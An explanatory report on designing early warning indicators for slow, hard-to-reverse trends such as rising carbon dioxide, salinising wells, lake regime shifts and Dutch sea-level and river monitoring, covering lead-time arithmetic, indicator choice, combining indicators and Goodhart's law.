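# Early warning indicators for slow, hard-to-reverse trends, and when to act on them

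## What early warning means for slow trends that are hard to reverse

An early warning system is a standing arrangement for detecting a coming harm while people can still do something about it. Someone measures a quantity at regular intervals and issues a warning when it reaches a level set in advance. Whoever receives the warning may or may not act on it. The familiar systems warn of storms, tsunamis and earthquakes. Others track harms that build up over years or decades, such as the accumulation of gases in the atmosphere, the decline of a fish stock, or the growth of bad debt in a banking system.

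The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a hazard as a physical "event or trend" that may cause death, injury or damage. But designing a warning system for a trend is very different from designing one for an event. An earthquake, for example, begins at a particular second. The shaking is far stronger than background vibration, most of the damage follows within minutes, and nobody disputes afterwards that it happened.

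A slow trend has no clear moment of arrival, and even in hindsight it can be hard to date. Global Tipping Points (2023), an international assessment of abrupt changes in the Earth system, warns that scientists may not be able to confirm that some tipping points have been crossed until years or decades afterward. Measurements also scatter, often by more than the trend itself moves in a year, so a few bad or good readings may be due to chance. And much of the harm can become unavoidable before anyone sees any of it. Climate scientists call this committed harm, and it is the main reason waiting to see works worse for slow trends than common sense suggests.

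### How harm builds up before it shows

Carbon dioxide is a convenient example because the measurements are good and the physics is well understood. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, publishes the average concentration every year. WMO's *Carbon dioxide levels increase by record amount to new highs in 2024* gives 377.1 parts per million (ppm) for 2004, and WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives 426.8 ppm for 2025, about 53% above the 1750 level.

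The concentration rose by 3.5 ppm from 2023 to 2024, as Argus Media reported, but by only 2.8 ppm from 2024 to 2025, according to Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026). Oksana Tarasova of the WMO attributed the smaller rise to fewer fires and to the recovery of plants and soils after the 2023/24 El Niño, a recurrent warming of the Pacific. An analyst who followed only the annual rise would have seen it shrink by a fifth in a year when the concentration set a record. The smaller rise was still above the 2011–2020 average of 2.4 ppm a year, which was three times the pace of the 1960s.

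The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises for as long as more is added than removed. About half of what people emit each year stays in the air, while land and oceans absorb the rest. A modest cut in emissions therefore slows the rise but doesn't stop it.

Even if carbon dioxide emissions stopped completely, much of the rise in concentration would last for centuries. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, used a climate model in which emissions grew by 2% a year until the concentration reached a chosen peak, then stopped at once. At the end of the millennium, about 40% of the rise above the pre-industrial level remained. During the build-up, roughly 50% of the carbon people have emitted is in the air. Roughly 20% is still there once the carbon has spread through the deep ocean, and 20 divided by 50 is 40%. A concentration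 that peaked at 800 ppm, which is 520 above the pre-industrial 280, would therefore settle at 280 + 0.4 × 520, or about 490 ppm.

Temperature hardly falls after emissions stop. In the same runs, it stays within about half a degree of its level at that point until the year 3000. The ocean slows warming by absorbing heat, but it absorbs less as it warms, which nearly cancels the cooling effect of falling carbon dioxide.

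Sea level lags further still. Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, estimated how much rise by the year 2300 the emissions up to a given date make unavoidable. They used a simplified climate model, dropped emissions abruptly to zero at different dates, and let the model run on. Their median estimates, in metres above the average of 1995–2014, are these:

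| Emissions continue until | Very stringent cuts | Roughly current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2030 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2050 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 2090 | 0.44 | 1.08 |

The two policies differ by a centimetre in the 2030 row and by 64 centimetres in the 2090 row, so the 2030 row alone would make the choice seem unimportant. The ranges around these numbers are wide (the likely range for the 1.08 figure is 0.69 to 1.77), and Nauels and colleagues call the behaviour of ice sheets deeply uncertain. But the lag comes from the slowness of oceans and ice, which nobody doubts.

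The future rise is not yet settled. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009), a comment on the work of Solomon and colleagues on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, draws the right distinction in its title. It is probably too late to prevent the first 0.29 metres, but more than half of the 1.08 metres still depends on what people do.

### Slow, costly or impossible to undo

The word "irreversible" needs a clearer definition than it usually gets. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 papers that made substantive use of irreversibility or reversibility, and found that about three quarters gave no definition. People use "irreversible" for at least three situations, and the value of a warning is different in each.

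Some changes reverse on their own once the pressure stops, but slowly. The IPCC calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that time scale. An earlier IPCC definition, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), compared the recovery time with the time the damage had taken. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a lake polluted for ten years needs forty years to clear. Under the earlier definition, the damage is irreversible. Under the newer one, it is irreversible for a fisherman thinking about the next decade but reversible for a planner thinking about the next century. In this sense, "irreversible" means little without a stated time scale. Solomon and colleagues gave one, counting as irreversible any change that would last beyond the year 3000.

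People could reverse other changes, but only at high cost. Solomon and colleagues deliberately left out any technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. If such a technology worked at scale, the same concentration would be expensive to reverse rather than slow to reverse. Greenland's ice loss falls between the slow and costly categories. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), lost ice there would return far more slowly than it is now melting, and only if the global temperature fell below its pre-industrial level.

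Other losses cannot be restored with any amount of time or money. Buhr and colleagues call this the categorical sense of irreversibility, and extinction is a clear example. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds losses for which something can be done, but not enough. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, had earlier pointed out that any loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since time runs one way. He therefore kept two useful meanings: the uniqueness of certain losses, and option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

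When a change is slow but reversible, a late warning means waiting years for recovery. When a change is expensive to reverse, a late warning means paying a bill, which people can compare with the price of prevention. When a loss is categorical, meaning it can't be reversed at all, a late warning is useless. Spending can be irreversible too. A town that builds a sea wall it turns out not to need does not get the money back, so the wish to be safe does not by itself settle whether to act early.

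### The vocabulary, on one imagined well

A hypothetical coastal town pumps its drinking water from a well near the sea. Every September an engineer measures the salt in the water. For years the underlying level is 40 units, and readings range from 35 to 45 depending on the rain. Then, in year 0, the town doubles its pumping, sea water begins to seep through the ground, and the underlying level starts to rise by 2 units a year.

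The salt reading is the *early warning indicator*, a measurement people watch because it tends to change before the harm occurs. The harm occurs at 100 units, the *danger threshold*, when the water becomes undrinkable and the ground will need a century to flush clean. Scatter in the readings hides the change at first, so a typical reading doesn't leave the old range until about year 3. The *detection delay* is the time between the real change and its appearance in the data.

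The council has set an *alarm level* of 70, the reading at which it will issue a warning. Readings will reach 70 in about year 15, or a year or two sooner if a dry summer raises one of them. The underlying level will reach 100 in year 30, but salt already moving through the ground would keep raising it for five years after the pumps slowed. The last useful date for acting is therefore year 25, ten years after a warning in year 15, when the level is 90 and people are still drinking the water. The *lead time* runs from the warning to that last useful date, and it is shorter than the time to the visible harm whenever the system has inertia.

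If the salt had levelled off at 66 by itself, and a dry summer pushed one reading to 71 before the next fell back, the council would give a warning and no harm would follow. This is a *false alarm*. If sea water broke in through a crack under the well between one September and the next, and made the water undrinkable before any reading had passed 70, the harm would come without a warning. This is a *miss*. An alarm level of 95 would be nearly as bad as a miss, because the warning would be correct but would come too late, in about year 27. An alarm level of 60 would give the council five more years, but it would also cause more false alarms.

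A test borehole closer to the shore would turn salty before the well did, so it would be a *leading indicator* of trouble at the well. Complaints about the taste would be a *lagging indicator*. The alarm level of 70 becomes a *trigger* if the council decides in advance to halve pumping when a reading reaches it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The council knows what salt does to drinking water, but often nobody knows what harm a new technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, built a well-known argument on this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but know too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus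 and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee leaded petrol or polluted air. Decades later the effects were well known, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling describe another version he found in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the resulting growth in demand makes the forecast look right.

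Slow trends put people in much the same position, since a trend is easiest to change while its readings are still hard to tell from random variation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, still uses this argument to discuss when to act.

Collingridge thought people could do something about the dilemma, but he did not expect better forecasts to solve it. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct. Croy reports that he called a decision *corrigible* when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that in practice this favours keeping several options open, choosing many small units over a few very large ones, and preferring low fixed costs when nobody can tell what a later correction would cost. Collingridge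 admitted that such flexibility is usually expensive. An early warning system lets people discover a mistake quickly, but whether they can repair it cheaply depends on choices they made long before any alarm.

Croy identified a problem with Collingridge's remedy, corrigibility. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it or how much flexibility was worth paying for. Corrigibility therefore seems to need some of the prediction that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy sensibly responds that most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and that the useful work is to find out how much one can predict.

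*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, challenges the dilemma itself. New technologies often carry familiar risks. A novel engine, for example, still emits combustion fumes, whose effects chemists already know. For most pollutants of this kind, rich democracies let the problem grow and later caught up with it, which the strict form of the dilemma says is impossible. This is a convincing answer to the strict form, but the article acknowledges that catching up late counts as success only where nature does not collapse or pass a point of no return in the meantime. That is uncertain for the trends in this report. The article also identifies types of risk that have been harder to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

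Even timely knowledge may not be enough. The same article cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can sustain. They argued that political pressure leads people to interpret this uncertainty optimistically, so overfishing continues under laws meant to prevent it. A warning system is open to the same optimism if nobody decides what a bad reading would mean before it arrives.

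### The order of the work

Planning an early warning starts with working out how much notice the response needs, because without that figure nobody can judge whether an indicator is early enough. The next steps are to choose what to measure and then to work out how to tell a real change from random variation. Testing the indicator against past cases then shows how often it would have missed the harm and how often it would have raised a false alarm. People can use those error rates to decide when to act on an uncertain signal. It is best to agree on the response before the alarm comes, since every month of argument afterward shortens the time left to act.

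## Working out how early the warning must come

The council in the coastal town has ten years between its warning and the last useful date for acting. Whether that is enough depends on what the council plans to do. It could order the pumps to slow down within a month. But if the town cannot do without the water and needs a pipeline from an inland reservoir, the pipeline would take three years to agree on and eight to build. That is one year more than the council has, so its alarm level of 70 would be too high. The warning would have to come in year 14, when the salt is at 68.

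Planners find this figure by starting from the danger threshold and working backwards, taking off one delay at a time.

### The four delays

Detecting comes first and includes any wait for the next measurement. Deciding lasts from the warning until a binding commitment, and includes checking the reading, arguing about it and finding the money. Carrying out the response lasts until the pipeline delivers water. The system's inertia is how long things keep getting worse after that, as with the five years of salt already moving through the ground.

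*Baltic Sea ecosystem-based management under climate change*, a synthesis of research on managing that sea, lists the same four delays: in policy, in implementation, in the ecosystem's response and in detection by monitoring. Together they give the latest useful start:

latest start = date of crossing − (detecting + deciding + carrying out + inertia)

Lead time only has to cover deciding on a response and carrying it out, because detection is finished by the time the warning goes out and inertia continues after the last useful date for action.

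One indicator may need several alarm levels, because a pipeline needs years and a pumping order needs weeks. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, make this point about climate tipping points and suggest a "dashboard" of warnings for people who need different lead times. They also argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. A warning that a system will tip some day cannot be checked, and it is little help to anyone who has to finish eleven years of work before it tips.

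### A quantity that doubles every four months

A quantity that doubles every 4 months and now stands at one eighth of its danger threshold will reach the threshold in month 12, after three doublings. If detecting the trend takes 2 months, deciding what to do takes 3, carrying out the decision takes 3, and inertia adds 1 more, the whole process takes 9 months and must start by month 3.

| Month | Level, as a share of the danger threshold | Stage |
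|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | Today |
| 3 | 21% | Last measurement that can start the process in time |
| 5 | 30% | The result comes out, and the warning with it |
| 8 | 50% | People decide |
| 11 | 84% | The response is fully in place |
| 12 | 100% | Growth stops, just at the threshold |

The alarm level is therefore about 21% of the danger threshold. When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, this share is 2^(−total delay / doubling time), here 2^(−9/4), or 0.21. It doesn't depend on the quantity's current level. Each additional 4 months of delay halves the alarm level.

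The doubling time matters just as much. If the quantity doubled every 3 months instead of 4, it would cross the threshold in month 9, and the nine months of work would have to begin today.

The threshold is often uncertain too. If the true value could be half or twice the estimate, the crossing falls anywhere from month 8 to month 16, and the latest start anywhere from a month ago to month 7. Waiting to learn the true value uses up the time left to act. A planner who can't rule out the low value has to shorten one of the delays, and the time spent deciding is usually the easiest to shorten.

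A linear trend with the same start and the same crossing date rises by about 7 percentage points a month and reaches 34% in month 3, so the alarm level can be higher. But uncertainty about the threshold affects its timetable more. Halving the threshold moves the crossing to month 5, and doubling it moves the crossing to month 26. That is a range of 21 months, compared with 8 for the doubling quantity.

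Treating exponential growth as linear makes it seem that there is more time to act than there is. In the first three months, the quantity in the table rises from 12.5% to 21%, a little under 3 points a month. At that pace, the remaining 79 points would take another 28 months, but they take only 9 because the quantity keeps doubling. Anyone tracking a compounding quantity, such as an infection or a measure of AI capability, can avoid this error by counting doublings.

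### Remedies that work fast and remedies that work slowly

Readings from an ecosystem can become more variable before it changes abruptly. In 2009, Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a computer model of a lake fishery to examine whether managers who see this sign still have time to avert the change. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) summarises their answer. Their model grew out of experiments on whole lakes, according to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, a later modelling paper.

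In the model, large fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones. While large fish are plentiful, they keep the number of small fish low, and their young survive. Once large fish become scarce, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the large fish cannot recover. Anglers can cause this collapse by taking adult large fish, and people who build along the shore can cause it by clearing away the fallen trees in which the young hide.

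*Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009) reported that, in a model of a lake, managers could stop angling as late as 10 years into a collapse of the fish population and still reverse it. Restoration of shoreline habitat had to begin at least 45 years before the collapse started. The lake and fish were the same in both cases, so the timing differed only because managers can stop angling almost at once, while habitat recovers gradually.

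The indicators rose sharply only once the collapse was under way. This was late but still useful for angling, provided managers acted immediately, but at least 45 years too late for shoreline building. Biggs and her co-authors recommended that researchers look for critical levels of an indicator at which to act, instead of trying to detect changes in it.

Their model had no separate term for the time managers take to decide, but the one in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) did. It represents a lake that turns from clear to murky as phosphorus builds up, with most values taken from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. In the slow response, managers wait 10 years and then take 50 more to halve the inflow of phosphorus. In the fast response, they begin at once and end the inflow within 2 years.

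When the phosphorus came from a pipe, even the slow response prevented the shift if managers had 30 years' warning. When it came from farmland, the fast response needed at least 35 years' warning and the slow one at least 70. Soil stores phosphorus and goes on releasing it into the lake long after farmers stop adding more.

The 30-year figure is only half the 60 years the slow response takes to complete, because a partial response was enough in this model. After 30 years, managers have been cutting for 20, and if they cut at an even pace, they have reduced the discharge by only about a fifth. The four-part sum includes the full time needed to complete a response, so it overstates the warning needed wherever a partial response already helps. The sum can be corrected by counting the time spent carrying out the response only until it is strong enough to prevent the crossing.

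Contamin and Ellison also tested how much warning six indicators could give. The best two were reliable up to 40 years ahead for the pipe, but only about 5 years ahead for farmland. The pipe warning left even slow managers ten years to spare, while the farmland warning came some thirty years too late for even the fastest managers imaginable. The exact years shouldn't be applied to any real lake, because they come from a simulated one with random variation that the modellers chose. It is still worrying that farmland pollution needed the most warning and gave the least.

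### Coming back after the crossing

In slow systems, there may still be time to act after the threshold is crossed, which the sum does not allow for. Terry Hughes and colleagues argued in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* (2013) that many ecosystems take a long time to change after passing a tipping point. During that time, people can still bring them back by reducing the pressure on them, before the new state locks in. The slowness also makes the change easy to miss or deny.

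Biggs and her co-authors also found borrowed time, in the 10 years during which a halt to angling still worked. The shoreline result seems to be the opposite because the outcome depends on how quickly people can bring the pressure back below the threshold, compared with how quickly the system moves away once it is past it.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, put this comparison into a formula. Let R be the largest amount by which the pressure exceeds the threshold, and t the time it spends above. The system avoids tipping if

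d × R × t² ≤ 16 (approximately)

where d describes the system. To find d, take the rate at which the system recovers from a small disturbance, square it, and divide by the remaining distance to the threshold, all measured just short of the threshold. A system that recovers slowly has a small d and can tolerate a larger or longer excess. Time counts more heavily than size because it enters as a square: an excess that lasts twice as long must be four times smaller.

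Ritchie and his co-authors tried the formula on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the land and air reflect too much sunlight. The threshold is a reflected share of about 0.53. In one run, the share stayed above the threshold for 11 of the model's time units (t) and peaked 0.02 above it (R), and the monsoon weakened and then recovered. In another, the share stayed above the threshold for 13.3 units and peaked 0.03 above it, and the monsoon shut down. The limit on R × t² for this model is about 4.4, and the value was 2.4 in the first run and 5.3 in the second.

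The formula holds when the pressure changes slowly compared with the system and turns around smoothly. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that the shape of an overshoot, as well as its height and duration, affects whether it is safe. Random disturbances can also tip a system even if the pressure never reaches the threshold.

Slowness can therefore help or hurt, depending on which part of the system is slow. A lake that takes decades to turn murky gives people time after it crosses the threshold. Soil that leaks phosphorus for decades takes time away, because it keeps the pressure on the lake high whatever farmers do. The soil's delay counts as inertia in the sum for how early the warning must come. The lake's delay is extra time outside that sum, and relying on it would be rash, since people may not learn when the lake crossed the threshold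 until that time has run out.

### The time it takes to decide and build

The usual error in this calculation is to count the detection delay but leave out the time people need to decide and build. Modellers make this error too. Martin, Schlüter and Blenckner observe in *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* that most models of such shifts, including the fishery model, assume that a management decision takes effect at once.

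In the doubling example, someone who allowed only for the 2 months of detection would set the alarm at 71% of the danger threshold. The warning would go out in month 12, on the day the quantity crossed the threshold. Deciding on a response would take another three months and carrying it out three more, so it would be in place in month 18, when the quantity was nearly three times the threshold.

Martin and colleagues added policy and implementation delays to a model of a Swedish-style lake that receives sewage from 100 house owners in a municipality. The lake tips at a nutrient level of 2.1. The policy lag is the time from crossing that threshold to the new rule, and the implementation lag is the time from the rule until 95% of the owners have upgraded their treatment systems. If the rule took effect instantly, action at 2.0 restored the lake easily, while after action at 2.5 the pike took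 about 20 years to recover. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020) reports that when the model included real house owners' reluctance, restoration took close to 40 years if the rule took effect five years after the crossing.

Faster implementation can partly make up for a slow decision. When the lake was shifting fastest, owners had to be 50% more willing to upgrade to offset a five-year delay in the rule. Overall, though, restoration time depended more on the date of the rule than on owners' willingness to upgrade.

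Real decisions have often taken far longer than five years. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025) reviewed 101 publications in *Time lags in environmental governance*. They cite United Nations figures showing that global action came 13 years after the first scientific publication on damage to the ozone layer, and 55 to 58 years after the first publications on mercury, the insecticide DDT and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. In North America, 27 years passed between the discovery of acid rain in 1963 and the 1990 law that dealt with it.

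Part of each figure is scientific work to establish the cause, which counts as detection time, and a single town can decide faster than the world's governments. But deciding alone can take years. Officials spent six years preparing the European Union's marine strategy directive and seven preparing the Baltic Sea Action Plan, and the countries around the Baltic then still had to carry them out.

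## Choosing what to measure

The council with the salty well needs eleven years to get its pipeline, which rules out some measures. Complaints about the taste would come far too late, when the salt is close to 100. The volume of water pumped would give the most notice, because pumping doubled before any salt moved. But some wells near the sea can be pumped heavily without turning salty, so a council that went by volume alone might build a pipeline it didn't need. Salt in a borehole near the shore would give earlier warning than complaints and be a more reliable sign than volume.

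### From driver to harm

An analyst can find candidates like these by writing out the chain of causes that ends in the harm and listing possible measurements at each link. The chain starts with a *driver*, the pressure that causes the change. The driver alters the *state* of the system, and the altered state has an *impact* on people or whatever they want to protect. For drought, Rogers's *Is it time to devise a faster response to slow onset disasters?* lists measures from the later links of the chain, including seed stocks, food prices, cattle sales and the number of meals people eat in a day.

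| Link | Salt in the well | Drought and hunger | River floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Volume pumped | Rainfall | Rainfall, paving of land |
| State | Salt in the borehole, then in the well | Seed stocks, food prices | River flow |
| Impact | Complaints about the taste | Cattle sales, meals per day | Flood damage |

Measures near the driver of a trend usually change first and are less noisy. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, explain that many other influences affect measures closer to the harm. Flood damage, for example, can rise because people have built more houses beside a river that hasn't changed. But the further a measure is from the harm, the more can happen in between to prevent it.

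Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, write the trade as a product:

informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how closely an indicator follows the uncertainty that matters for the decision. Observability is how well the available data reveal the indicator, free of bias and random scatter. An indicator that scores close to zero on either is nearly useless, however well it scores on the other. For a city behind a dyke, the most relevant indicator is the size of the once-a-century flood, but thirty years of data is far too little to show a change in it.

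Haasnoot and her co-authors begin with the decisions that the indicators should inform and the assumptions on which the plan rests. Next they ask which developments could force one of those decisions or make an assumption false, and only then do they choose what to measure. This order keeps analysts from settling for whatever data they happen to have. The drawback, which Haasnoot and her co-authors admit, is that people who watch only for what matters to the current plan may overlook a development that the planners never considered.

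### What to reject

A candidate has to meet six requirements, and each one rules something out.

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A causal link to the harm | A measure that has only happened to move with the harm in the past |
| Enough lead time | A measure that moves after the last useful date for acting |
| A trend that is large relative to the noise | Rare extremes, such as the worst flood in ten years |
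| Regular and stable measurement | Surveys that people carry out only after a bad year |
| Resistance to manipulation | Figures from officials whose careers depend on them |
| Credibility with those who must act | A measure that decision-makers don't understand, or whose source they distrust |

Few measures meet all six. Credibility often conflicts with lead time, because people find damage more convincing than an early shift in an average.

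The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, set up a Signal Group of ten experts to report when the plan needed changing. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, some of the people consulted didn't see the point of the group, since the programme already used scenarios and revised its plans every six years. An evaluation from Deltaprogramma (2022) recommended giving the group a visible place in the programme, a link to the Delta Commissioner and a strategy for making its advice known. The group now advises the commissioner every year, according to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group*. It is still unclear whether such advice leads to better-timed decisions, and *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise*, by Dutch scientists and policymakers, recommends research on this question.

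### How long the Dutch indicators would take

Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation*, compared measures of the river Rhine by simulation. They generated twenty artificial records of daily flow for 2001–2100 in an unchanged climate, and then altered the weather in each to follow a mild or a strong warming scenario. A measure gave a signal in the year when its value in a warmed record left the range of all twenty unwarmed ones. The results for strong warming were these:

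| Measure of the Rhine | Signal in half the records | Signal in all records |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days a year below 1,200 m³ per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Times the national drought committee would meet | 2065 | 2079 |
| Low flow that comes once in 10 years | 2078 | 2096 |
| Days a year above 6,000 m³ per second | 2043 | Not by 2100 |
| Peak flow that comes once in 10 years | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
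| Average flow, December to March | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

No measure of high flow gave a clear signal in time, even though people in the Netherlands fear floods most. The once-in-10-years low flow was also unreliable, because a signal could appear and then vanish. Extremes make poor indicators because each estimate depends on so few events. About three such low flows occur in thirty years, while a July-to-October average uses 123 days of every year. Averaging isn't always enough, because the natural swings in winter flow were too large for even an average to give a clear signal.

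In the mild scenario, none of the low-flow measures gave a signal in even half the records by 2100, so a planner who saw no signal could not conclude that the climate had not changed.

The same team showed the simulated flows to students and water professionals, a stretch of years at a time, and asked what they would do. The participants reacted to floods and mostly overlooked low flows, which would have been the better guide. One participant concluded after fifty years without a severe flood that nothing was happening, but the record came from the strong warming scenario, and two large peaks followed within a decade.

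Three years later, Haasnoot and colleagues applied a standard statistical significance test to three indicators under strong warming. They expected sea level to show a signal first, on average before 2035. They expected one in the precipitation deficit, the amount by which evaporation exceeds rainfall, in about 2025–2035, and one in average summer flow in 2035–2045. The date for summer flow is at least a decade later than in the earlier study, which used a different test and a slightly different season. A detection date is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

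Another suggestion is to use summer flow as a stand-in for flood risk, because summers become drier as winter peaks grow in the scenario studied. This gives an earlier signal, but only if drier summers and larger winter peaks do occur together, as the climate models project.

CLO's *Sea level*, an official Dutch indicator for 1891–2012, showed a steady rise of 1.9 millimetres a year and no acceleration. About a decade later, analysts at the research institute Deltares reported an acceleration for the first time. PreventionWeb's *Sea level on Dutch coast rose further in 2022* gives their figures as 1.8 millimetres a year until thirty years ago and 2.9 since. Yearly variation makes such a change hard to detect sooner. According to Deltares' *Zeespiegelmonitor* (2023), the level varies by about 10 centimetres from year to year, about as much as it rises in 34 years at the faster rate.

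Part of that variation has known causes. *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands* removed the effects of wind and a slow tidal cycle from existing tide-gauge records and found that the acceleration had begun in the 1960s. An analyst who finds an indicator too noisy should try to subtract the noise that physics can explain before looking for another indicator.

### When several indicators are better than one

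A second indicator can give a different lead time. Raso and his co-authors tested this on floods at Niamey, the capital of Niger, where levees hold a flow of 2,000 m³ per second. They imagined that a plan had been adopted in 1985 to raise the levees once floods above that level were expected more often than once in 25 years, and ran it on the real river data up to 2013. The two indicators were the average yearly peak flow over the past 15 years and the highest peak flow over the past 25.

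The average began to climb in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible alarm levels in 2012. The maximum stayed below all of its alarm levels until 2010 and clearly passed them in 2012. Raso and colleagues call the average an early warning and the maximum a confirmation. The average passed its highest alarm level no earlier than the maximum passed its own, but its long climb would have given planners time to draw up designs. This evidence comes from one episode on one river, and Raso and colleagues acknowledge that even the two indicators together did not give a clear-cut answer.

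The average would also hardly move if floods became more variable, even though the river would overtop the levees more often. The maximum responds to both kinds of change, so Raso and colleagues judge it *complete*, meaning that it covers every uncertainty that could make the plan fail. They balance completeness against *parsimony*, which means using as few indicators as possible. One indicator can cover two causes if the response to both is the same. For example, a city that would raise its levees whether the extra water came from heavier rain or from paved land can measure only the river.

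Using several indicators can also help because their errors may cancel, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose two indicators each give a false alarm in 10% of years. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same year only 1% of the time. If the same dry summer pushes up the salt in both the well and the borehole, shared false alarms could occur in close to 10% of years, and the second reading adds only what Raso and colleagues call an "illusory sense of confirmation".

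Waiting for both indicators also means missing more real changes. If each detects 80% of real changes, and they miss independently, waiting for both catches only 64%. Acting on either one raises detection to 96% but also raises false alarms to 19% of years.

The same limit applies to averaging. If *n* indicators are equally noisy and each pair has correlation *r*, the noise in their average, as a share of the noise in one, is

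√(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging four equally noisy indicators halves the noise if their errors are uncorrelated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reduces the noise only to 79% of a single indicator's, and adding more indicators can't reduce it below 71%.

Combining indicators into one index can hide a signal. Suppose the town averages five independent measures, each scaled so that its usual scatter is 1, and the borehole reading rises by 3 while the others stay flat. That rise is three times the usual scatter, so it is easy to see in the borehole data. The index rises by only 0.6 against a usual scatter of 0.45, which could easily be chance. If two other measures each fell by 1.5 in the same year, the index wouldn't move at all.

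Giving the borehole 60% of the weight and each of the other measures 10% would make the rise 2.8 times the noise, but the town would have had to know beforehand which measure would move. It is safer to publish the separate readings beside the index and set an alarm level for each important one. The Dutch monitoring plan kept its indicators separate, with a short list of those that decision-makers need and a longer list to help analysts interpret the short one.

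### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, a longtime economic adviser at the Bank of England, noticed in the 1970s that relationships between money and the rest of the economy were breaking down. The problem seemed worst for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets. He remarked at a conference in 1975 that a pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. He says in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant the line as a joke. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

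An indicator can stop working once people act on it, even if nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. A teaching text from Lancaster University imagines a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. Ring sales might have been a fair indicator of future births before the restriction, but they would no longer be one afterward, because rings don't cause births.

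Cheating makes an indicator less reliable, as China's air pollution data show. The central government made cleaner air one of the targets that affected local officials' promotion, but left those officials to collect the data. From 2012 it automated the monitoring stations so that they sent readings to the capital in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities.

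Reported levels of PM10, a class of fine airborne particles, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the later average of 99.5. The method of measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at that date. The most likely explanation is that officials had been leaving out the worst hours or reporting lower numbers. Underreporting tended to be greater where pollution was worse, so the data were least reliable where people most needed a warning. After the switch, online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply.

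A trigger creates the same temptation. Once a reading of 70 means the town must halve its pumping, everyone who depends on the water has a reason to want a reading below 70, and an engineer under pressure could get one by sampling after heavy rain. Two partial remedies are to have someone with no stake in the result take the reading, and to keep a second measurement with no rewards or penalties attached, such as the satellite data in China.

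### Losing sight of the trend

Changes in measurement can obscure a trend even when the readings are reported honestly. If the town's engineer bought a new meter in year 6 that read 4 units low, it would hide two years of rising salt. Running the old and new meters side by side for a few seasons would reveal the difference. Measuring only every third year to save money could delay detection by another two years.

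Real records have similar problems. Deltares excluded Delfzijl, one of the six Dutch tide stations, from its analysis because the ground there is sinking quickly. An error in the starting level can matter as much as an error in the trend, because the measured rise can be correct while the sea is much closer to the danger threshold than planners think. Dutch News' *Sea levels much higher than assumed, Dutch scientists discover* (2026) reports that calculation errors had put the sea about 30 centimetres too low in some places and up to a metre and a half too low in others.

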